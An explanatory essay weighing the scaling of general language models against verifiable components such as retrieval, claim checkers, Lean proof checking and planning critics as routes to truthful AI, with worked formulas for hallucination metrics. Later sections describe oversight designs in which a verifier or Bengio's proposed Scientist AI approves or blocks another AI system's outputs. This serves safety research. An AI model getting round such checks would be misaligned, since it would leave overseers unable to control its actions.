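# Scaling General Language Models versus Building Verifiable Components for Truthful AI

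## What the two routes are and how truthfulness is measured

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write fluent answers on almost any subject, and some of those answers are false. A company or government that wants fewer false answers can fund two broad kinds of work. One is scaling, which means adding parameters, data or computation to improve a general model, a large language model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. The other is building components, which are parts of an AI system that each do one defined job and that engineers can test and replace separately. Examples include a search system that finds documents for the model and a program that checks mathematical proofs. The choice involves large sums, since developing a leading general system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International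 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the technology.

### How developers make and scale a general model

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula full of adjustable numbers. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and they determine what comes out for a given input. Developers set them in stages. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text and predicts, over and over, the next word (strictly the next token, which may be a piece of a word). At each position it assigns a probability to every candidate, and the probability of a whole text is the product:

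p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

When the model assigns a low probability to the actual next word, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise it. Pretraining repeats this for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the parameters come to encode spelling, grammar and many facts. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training sentences aren't labelled true or false, and the network is trained only on examples of fluent text.

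The next stage is post-training, in which developers may train the model further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human ratings or from an automatic test of whether a piece of mathematics or code is right. Using automatic tests is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Developers can scale a model by adding parameters or training data, running more reinforcement learning, or letting it compute for longer when it answers, writing out intermediate steps before the final reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at answer time, and less from model size alone. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored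 one point below two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters on a broad index of ability. The index averages many kinds of test, so models with similar scores may still differ in how many facts they know.

### Four kinds of component

Retrieval fetches documents for a model to use when it answers. The model then doesn't have to rely on what it learned in pretraining, but it still has to choose what to search for. The AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives an example in the launch article for its knowledge test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). When asked about "MCP", a model with too little background knowledge may search for "Multi Client Persistence" when the questioner clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

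A specialised model is one that developers have trained or adapted for one field or task, for instance by giving a general model further training on radiological images. The line between specialised and general-purpose models is blurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to many tasks. Small specialised models may also owe much of their ability to large general ones through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation costs little, but it needs a teacher, so it cannot directly improve the best models. Some spending on components therefore depends on what others have already spent on scaling.

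A checker accepts or rejects an answer that another system produced. Claim checkers do this for ordinary prose by comparing statements in the answer with evidence such as retrieved documents. A claim checker is often a language model itself and makes mistakes, so the key measure is its false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts.

Formal proof checkers work on mathematics and software. The best known is Lean, a formal language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. A checker can be sound, meaning that it never accepts an answer that fails a stated specification, which defines exactly what a correct answer must satisfy. If the specification is wrong, a sound checker will still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

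### Three contrasts that the debate merges

People who argue about the two routes tend to picture two extremes, a single giant model answering from memory and a set of small specialised tools that check one another's work. These extremes differ in three ways: the model may be general or specialised, the system may consist of one model or several parts, and its answers may go out unchecked or only after a program or a person checks them. The three choices are independent, so all eight combinations are possible.

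| Model | Parts | Answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | One | Unchecked | A chatbot answering from its parameters alone |
| General | One | Checked | The same chatbot, with a lawyer verifying every citation |
| General | Several | Unchecked | A chatbot with web search; nobody compares its answer with the pages |
| General | Several | Checked | A chatbot with web search and a claim checker |
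| Specialised | One | Unchecked | A radiology model reporting straight to the patient |
| Specialised | One | Checked | The same model, with a radiologist reading every scan |
| Specialised | Several | Unchecked | A legal model with a search system for case law |
| Specialised | Several | Checked | A theorem-proving model whose proofs go through Lean |

Commercial products already mix these features. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with web access and other software. Training mixes them too. When developers use verifiable rewards, a checker shapes the general model's parameters, even if no checker runs when the model answers users.

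Whether a model is general or specialised is a separate question from whether its answers are checked. If a general model beats a medical model on medical questions, that doesn't show whether either one should go unchecked. An experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of checking almost completely, because it used no specialised model and no outside source of facts. A general model answered each of 4,326 short factual questions twice, independently. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system declined to answer if they did not. With OpenAI's GPT-5, correct answers fell from 49% to 42% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

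### Truthful and honest

"Truthful" and "honest" are near-synonyms in everyday speech, but for AI systems they call for different tests. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define them like this, together with a third term, for any statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

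A system is truthful if it is both honest and free from delusion. Honesty alone is not enough, because a system can sincerely repeat a mistake. An evaluator can test truthfulness by comparing a system's statements with the world, but testing honesty requires first finding out what the system believes, and it is unclear what beliefs, if any, a language model has. Evans and colleagues also worry that if training rewards both honesty and some useful falsehood, a system could satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood.

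They also describe a difficulty that is worse for systems made of many parts. A company's spokesperson may sincerely tell the public something her colleagues know to be wrong, in which case the company has misled people even though its spokesperson was sincere. Similarly, an AI system with several interacting parts could state a falsehood without any identifiable part contradicting its own beliefs. A truthfulness standard still applies in that case because it depends only on the system's output. This makes truthfulness the more workable standard for comparing one large model with an assembly of components, and most of the measurements use it.

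No system that says much can be perfectly truthful, so Evans and colleagues propose the weaker standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that a contemporary AI system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. But a system can also avoid falsehoods by saying little or nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a database of questions and answers joined to a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it outputs "I don't know" for anything it can't look up or calculate. This system never states a falsehood, but it is of little use. A measure of truthfulness therefore has to count the true things a system fails to say as well as the false things it says.

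### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A hallucination is a plausible false or unsupported statement presented as fact. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call this kind of hallucination extrinsic because it conflicts with the training data or the outside world. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with the user's own prompt. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the correct answer is 1. Giving the model more documents would help with the birthday but not the letter count.

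Abstention means declining to answer or responding "I don't know." To abstain at the right times, a model needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to be right. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches how often the model is right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is different from knowledge, because a model that gives each of its answers 30% confidence and gets 30% of them right is perfectly calibrated even though most of its answers are wrong.

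More knowledge does not always improve calibration. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Post-training can also worsen calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

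### The formulas, with two models compared

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests factual recall and scores abstention separately from error. A model gets questions with short, definite answers, has no search or other tools, and is told that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. A second language model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke. The reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, and "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

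Write c for the number of correct answers, p for partly correct, i for incorrect and a for abstentions. Then:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score, which the 2025 paper calls the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions and give no partly correct answers.

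| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 50 |
| Incorrect | 15 | 2 |
| Abstained | 5 | 48 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 15/20 = 75% | 2/50 = 4% |
| Net score | 65 | 48 |
| Errors among attempted answers | 15/95 = 15.8% | 2/52 = 3.8% |

The models are invented but plausible. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leading model has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, while other models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

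The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to get right that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Model A failed to get 20 questions right and answered 15 of them wrongly, so its rate is 75%. This does not mean that three quarters of all its answers are false. A model with 99 correct answers, one wrong answer and no abstentions would have a hallucination rate of 100%. The last row of the table shows how often an answer from each model is false, and A's figure there is about four times B's.

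Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let a correct answer be worth 1 to the user, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model that is right with probability q should answer only if q − L(1 − q) > 0, that is, if q > L/(1 + L). Accuracy corresponds to L = 0, where any guess is worth making, and the net score to L = 1, where a guess is worth making only above 50% confidence. Kalai and colleagues object in the 2026 paper that a 50% threshold does not suit every use, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

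On this scale, A is worth 80 − 15L and B is worth 50 − 2L. The two are equal when L = 30/13, or about 2.3, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 70%. Compared with B, A gives 43 more answers, 30 right and 13 wrong, so the user is choosing whether to accept extra answers that are right about 70% of the time.

A is the better choice for people who are collecting ideas, looking for leads they will follow up anyway, or running every answer past a good, quick check. B is better for someone who will act directly on an answer about, say, a drug dose or a legal deadline. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, A scores −55 and B scores 32. This comparison assumes that abstaining does no harm, which is roughly true when the user can ask someone else. When there is nobody else to ask, the case for A is stronger.

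OpenAI compared two of its small 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but the newer model is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 1/25 as much harm as a right answer does good. It is hard to think of a serious use where errors matter less than that.

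A model that abstained on every question would get a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. The formulas work only for questions with one short, agreed answer, so the four grades don't suit a long report containing fifty claims, some of them vague. The test allows no tools, so its scores describe a general model on its own. The same model may have a very different error rate inside a product with retrieval and a checker.

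## The case for scaling general models

Supporters of scaling expect a general model to eventually do on its own most of what engineers now build components to do. They cite the history of AI research and a measured relation between a model's size and how well it predicts text.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known version of the historical argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation have far outperformed methods that build in human knowledge. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. If computing power were fixed, researchers could improve a program only by adding knowledge of the subject. But far more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project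 takes, and the added knowledge tends to make the program harder to scale.

His examples come from four fields. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs containing knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and cylinders, but neural networks have since replaced those programs.

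Sutton sees the same pattern each time. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps in the short term, but progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning instead. If truthfulness follows this pattern, a hand-written list of trustworthy websites would reduce a chatbot's errors this year but hinder further improvement a few years later.

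A program can learn chess or Go by playing itself repeatedly, because the rules determine who won each game. Truthfulness is different because no such rule determines whether a statement about history or medicine is true.

### Scaling laws

The second line of evidence concerns loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces. For each token in a test text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token coming next. The loss is 0 if the probability was 100% and about 0.69 if it was 50%. Researchers average the loss over many tokens.

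Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α_N

- L is the average loss on text held back from training.
- N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions.
- N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³. It depends on how the text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning.
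- α_N is the exponent, about 0.076, which sets how quickly the loss falls as N grows.

The formula applies when the model has enough data and training that only its size limits performance. Doubling the number of parameters then lowers the loss by about 5%, since 2^−0.076 is about 0.95. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data and for computation. The exponent for computation is about 0.050, so ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much, if the trend held that far. These are steeply diminishing returns, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge. The result was so attractive because the trend was regular, which let developers train small models and estimate how well a much larger one would perform.

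Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra computation on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected this advice and concluded that parameters and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. Their formula is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are positive constants fitted to training runs. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data and training. E is the loss that scaling cannot remove, because even an ideal model cannot predict exactly what a person will write next.

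They tested the idea by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, an earlier model, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and about four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now train small models on far more text than that, because small models are cheaper to run.

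The forecasts are also less dependable than they may appear. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller training runs and tested how well it predicted the loss of larger ones. The predictions were poor, and they got worse as the gap in computation between the smaller and larger runs widened.

### Why lower loss is not the same as more truth

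A model achieves a low loss by matching what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose 60% of the web pages that mention a town's founding give the wrong year and 40% give the right one. A model that assigns the two years those same probabilities has an average loss of 0.67 on that token, the lowest possible. A model that gives the right year a 90% chance is much more truthful about the town, but its loss is 1.42, about twice as high.

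The loss also averages over every token, and most tokens depend more on grammar and style than on facts. A model could therefore improve its loss noticeably while learning few new facts. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls loss an imperfect proxy for that performance.

Advocates of scaling can reasonably argue that encyclopedias and conspiracy forums make different claims, so a model that predicts both well has to distinguish the claims typical of each. Its parameters then contain the accurate version, and post-training can teach it to give that version. Some evidence suggests that better pretraining helps. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Chinchilla got 43.6% right without seeing any worked examples, against 29.5% for Gopher. Hoffmann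 and colleagues concluded that better modelling of the training text alone can greatly improve results on this test. But this compares only two old models, and the better one still got more than half the questions wrong.

### The absorption argument

The case for putting the money into general models, and not into components, takes four steps:

1. Truthful answers need wide knowledge.
2. Judging a claim often needs as much knowledge as making it.
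3. General models can learn to search, use tools and check their own work.
4. The next general model will therefore absorb the parts that engineers build by hand around the current one.

People ask questions that span several fields. Whether a medicine is safe to take on a mountain trek depends on pharmacology, on how the body responds to altitude, and on how far away the nearest hospital is. Checking claims also requires broad knowledge. A claim checker that compares "the company's profit doubled in 2023" with the company's annual report has to distinguish operating profit from net profit, and allow for the possibility that the financial year ends in March or that a later report restated the figures. A small checker without this knowledge will accept some wrong claims and reject some right ones.

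There is good evidence that general models can learn the skills in the third step. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article from the AI news site Transformer, credits reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 compared its own answers, which is a simple case of a general model checking itself.

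The article also gives a small example of absorption. Unreasonable Labs, a start-up that combines language models with structured symbolic reasoning, reported that an engineer had asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light. The system proposed a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. The reporter and her editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, a general model, and got printable files for something similar. They judged the designs by eye and said they had no training in the field, so this doesn't show that the two would perform equally well. Scientists had been publishing on butterfly-wing lattices for decades, so the general model had probably learned the idea from their papers.

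General models can more plausibly absorb some components than others. A new model can easily replace a hand-written rule about when to search, or a small model that sorts questions by topic. But a model still needs a search engine after learning to use one, and still needs Lean to check the proofs it has learned to write. Checking a formal proof also takes far less knowledge than finding one, so the second step of the argument fails for formal proofs.

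The Bitter Lesson doesn't count against such components either. Sutton objects to building in human knowledge of a subject, whereas a proof checker contains rules of logic. It also becomes more useful as more computation goes into proposing proofs. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says AI does need "fancy algorithms" that scale with computation.

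### The weak claim and the strong claim

"Scaling works" can mean two things. The weak claim is that a system needs a large general model to be truthful across a wide range of subjects. The strong claim is that more parameters, data and computation will be enough to produce such a system, without a new kind of method or a separate checker.

Most public statements are about reaching human-level AI, which is a different goal from truthfulness. Someone could believe that scaling will produce a model as capable as a good lawyer and still want another lawyer to check its citations.

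Nando de Freitas, then at the AI company DeepMind, made the strong claim plainly in 2022: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes close to it. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he still believes a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute", that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic factors. These include the amount of computation, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a training goal that keeps working at any scale.

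Amodei gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Part of his remaining doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. This matters for truthfulness because many factual claims have no automatic test either. But he said he already sees models generalise substantially from tasks that developers can verify to tasks they can't.

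Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is closer to the weak claim. Transformer quotes him as saying there is a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing.

### Objections and replies

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, helped make scaling the dominant approach. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Now, he said, it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". The supply of text for pretraining is finite, and he doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything.

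His deeper worry was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a more broadly talented student who practised for 100 hours. If he is right, a model trained heavily on questions with checkable answers may not become equally careful about other questions. He rejects only the strong claim about scaling. Some readers took him to mean that scaling was over, but he clarified that it would continue to bring improvements without stalling, though "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025).

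Amodei answers that reinforcement learning is repeating the history of pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly. Models began to generalise with GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as developers move from mathematics contests to many kinds of task. He concedes that models need trillions of words to learn and people don't, and calls this a "genuine puzzle", but thinks it probably doesn't matter. He is arguing by analogy, and both men run companies that depend on their answers.

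Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has a more basic objection. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that he regards large language models as a dead end. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*“AI教父”杨立昆*, 2026), LeCun said in Seoul in October that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. He added that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. His new company, AMI Labs, works on world models, which are systems that learn physical regularities and predict the results of actions.

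Some researchers reply that a text predictor can form a world model. Transformer describes evidence on both sides. A small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. Another model learned to give almost perfect driving directions in New York, but its internal map was full of impossible routes. The New York result also raises a concern about truthfulness, because it shows that a model can answer familiar questions correctly without an accurate understanding of the subject. Still, LeCun's objection applies more to robots than to chatbots, since much of what people ask a chatbot is already written down.

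The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 2022 that scaling would reach its limits. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he declared that pure scaling had failed. He noted that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature, and that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. He added that extra computation at answer time was showing results mainly in mathematics and coding, where verified training data is plentiful. He also tested Grok 3, which had 15 times the computation of its predecessor, and it described an earthquake in Billings, Montana, that never happened.

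Scaling has not stopped working, and Transformer finds little hard evidence that it will soon. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier. But faster progress in general ability doesn't answer Marcus's complaint about invented facts, which has to be judged by measured error rates. Even he allows that scaling "may be part of the solution".

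Sutton himself is perhaps the most awkward critic for advocates of scaling. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told Patel that large language models learn to mimic people and have no "ground truth" to correct their output against. They use massive computation, but they also take in huge amounts of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson. Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience, since it already gets some answers right. Sutton replied that researchers could always have started from human knowledge and scaled up later, but in practice they had failed to move beyond it. He made an exception for mathematics, where a model can have the definite goal of finding a proof.

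### What would count against the scaling thesis

In 2020, scaling meant lowering the loss on the next token, but the term now also covers reinforcement learning and training to use tools. Sutskever says the label becomes "ambiguous" once developers use their computers for a different kind of training. Amodei says his 2017 document already included the goals used in reinforcement learning. When Patel objected that no public scaling law existed for reinforcement learning, Amodei pointed to other companies' reports that math contest scores rise by a roughly constant amount each time the amount of training is multiplied by the same factor. He said Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks.

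The broad definition still makes the thesis hard to refute. If training a model with a proof checker and connecting it to a search engine counts as scaling, then every success for components is also a success for scaling. A fairer test would fix the training method, increase the computation tenfold, and measure how far false answers fall at the same rate of abstention. Researchers could then compare that reduction with the one they get by spending the same money on retrieval and a checker. The absorption argument also implies that adding the same component will help each new generation of models less than the last, so it is wrong about any component whose benefit stays the same or grows.

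## The case for separate, checkable components

Supporters of separate components think some will stay useful however good general models become. Advocates of scaling expect the next general model to absorb the parts engineers build around the current one. The proposals for components range from dividing up the work to requiring a mathematical proof about the result.

### Services, experts and critics

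The engineer Eric Drexler set out the broadest proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each complete a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, rather than the single agent with its own goals that many writers had imagined. One service would develop new services, so the collection could become as capable as a single general agent. People would choose among proposals from several systems and could have other systems criticise those proposals. Drexler relied on the limits of each task and on independent systems checking one another, and gave no formal guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) credits him with a later design, the Open Agency Model, in which separate parts specify a problem, solve it and check the solution.

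AI21 Labs built a small, working modular system, described in *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022). It has a router and a set of expert modules, which may include neural networks, a calculator, a currency converter or a connection to a company's database. The router reads the question, picks an expert and passes it the information it needs. For a question about someone who had twelve balls and lost one, the router has to extract "12", "1" and "subtract", because the calculator accepts only numbers and operations. If no expert fits, the router sends the question to a general model.

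With this design, a router trained only on one-digit sums got every test addition right, up to nine digits. GPT-3, working without a calculator, got 26% of four-digit additions right and 9% of five-digit ones. Karpas and colleagues also promise that adding an expert won't make the existing experts worse, since developers train each one independently. But that promise doesn't cover the router, which needs retraining each time, or the fallback, where the user gets an ordinary unchecked answer. The general design is now common in products such as ChatGPT, although general models have learned to call tools themselves and often do the router's job.

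Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, use outside programs to test answers that a language model proposes. Their system works in a loop:

1. The language model proposes a plan and translates it into the format that each outside critic needs.
2. "Hard" critics test whether the plan is correct, for instance whether each step is possible and the total stays within budget. "Soft" critics, which can be language models, judge matters such as style.
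3. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the complaints into a new prompt and the model tries again.
4. The system returns a plan only when every hard critic accepts it.

If the hard critics are sound, they reject every plan that is incorrect under their model of the task. The language model may still never propose a correct plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone solved about 35% of 600 problems in Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order. In separate tests, feedback from a plan checker called VAL raised the success rate to 82% within 15 rounds, and to 70% on a set of delivery problems. When the researchers disguised Blocks World by renaming the blocks and actions, the model solved only about 10% of problems even with VAL's feedback. VAL checked plans just as reliably, but the model rarely proposed a valid one.

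Those models are now old, and the flat claim that language models can't plan has become hard to defend. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, work that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. But the guarantee in LLM-Modulo never depended on that claim, because VAL applies the same test whichever model proposes the plan.

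### Separating knowledge from the machinery that uses it

Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor of computer science at Oregon State University, wants to keep facts entirely outside the language model. In *What's Wrong with Large Language Models*, Dietterich (2024) argues that a language model resembles a statistical model of a database, but that people need the database itself. His example database lists four business leaders, three in California and one in Oregon. When asked where Karen Lynch works, the database returns "unknown" because she isn't in it. The statistical model returns California with 75% probability and Oregon with 25%, but the right answer is Rhode Island.

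Dietterich proposes a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, such as a link labelled "owner" between the television station KTNV-TV and the E. W. Scripps Company. The language model turns a question into a query, the graph returns the matching facts, and the model puts them into words. The model can also add new facts from documents to the graph. Dietterich expects such a system to be consistent, easy to update, able to name its sources and free of hallucinations. Expecting no hallucinations is too optimistic, because the graph can contain a false entry and the language model can misstate a true one. He acknowledges that people disagree about what is true, that scientific evidence may be inconclusive, and that simple links can't easily express general rules or continuing processes such as a battery running down.

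In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his co-author Hu divide the system differently, into a world model that holds knowledge and an inference machine that uses it to answer questions. Current language models do both jobs with one network. Bengio and Hu argue that the two parts need different sizes, as in Go, where the rules are few and simple but playing at champion level takes a very large neural network. In their view, the world model should be compact, because a large network can fit limited data in ways that fail on new cases. The inference machine should be large, and developers can train it on any number of invented questions by testing whether its answers agree with the world model.

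As Bengio and Hu say, this is an argument for scaling one part of the system. Training encourages agreement between the answers and the world model, so if the world model is wrong, even a perfect inference machine will give wrong answers.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, developed the idea into Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. Its world model would generate theories to explain the data, and its inference machine would weigh all of them when answering a question. In symbols:

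P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose one theory has a 70% probability and implies that a drug has a 1% chance of harming a patient. A rival theory has a 30% probability and implies a 40% chance. The combined estimate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40% = 12.7%. A system that used only the more likely theory would put the risk at 1%.

Scientist AI would learn to explain what people say instead of imitating it. If 60% of web pages gave the wrong year for a town's founding, it could in principle infer that they had copied one mistaken source. It could also check other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. Bengio and colleagues say that the training objective has a single best solution, which the system should approach as computation increases. A real system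 would only approximate that solution, and could still be wrong where the data were misleading.

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical framework for it in July, and later that month the chip company Nvidia donated computing to train and evaluate the system's core components (LawZero, 2026). In November Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article, still described the system as one researchers were building. The case for it so far is mainly theoretical.

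### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Bengio, want a quantitative guarantee before anyone relies on an AI system in a safety-critical setting. Their design has three parts:

- A world model predicts what would happen if the AI system produced a given output.
- A specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

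The AI system can be a general model that nobody fully understands, since its output takes effect only after the verifier approves it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. They place a standard set of tests at level 2 and consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee, because at that level an evaluator can calculate how much remains untested.

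The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If a proof covers n steps and the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the system meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

Dalrymple took the approach to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The original plan was to build proof tools, develop specialised AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the results in fields such as energy. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that he cancelled the specialised systems that November because general models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme instead expanded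 its proof tools to cover software and hardware as well as control systems.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme later dropped a planned second round of industrial applications and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that governments are now less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifier. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

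ARIA's decision is useful evidence about absorption because the people who made it strongly favoured components. They expected general models to take over proposing programs and proofs, and concluded that this made better proof tools more valuable.

### Groups of small models

Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia made a more commercial case in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). They argue that AI agents mostly use language models for narrow, repetitive jobs, such as choosing a tool or putting data into a fixed format. Small models can do these jobs, and the agent can call a large one when a task needs it.

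In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the single large model with "societies" of specialists. Developers would first write down the structure of a field in a knowledge graph or formal logic, then generate training exercises from it and train a small model on them. A coordinating model would split up each question, send the pieces to the right specialists and combine their replies. Belova and colleagues think this would use less energy, run partly on people's own devices and make each model easier to validate.

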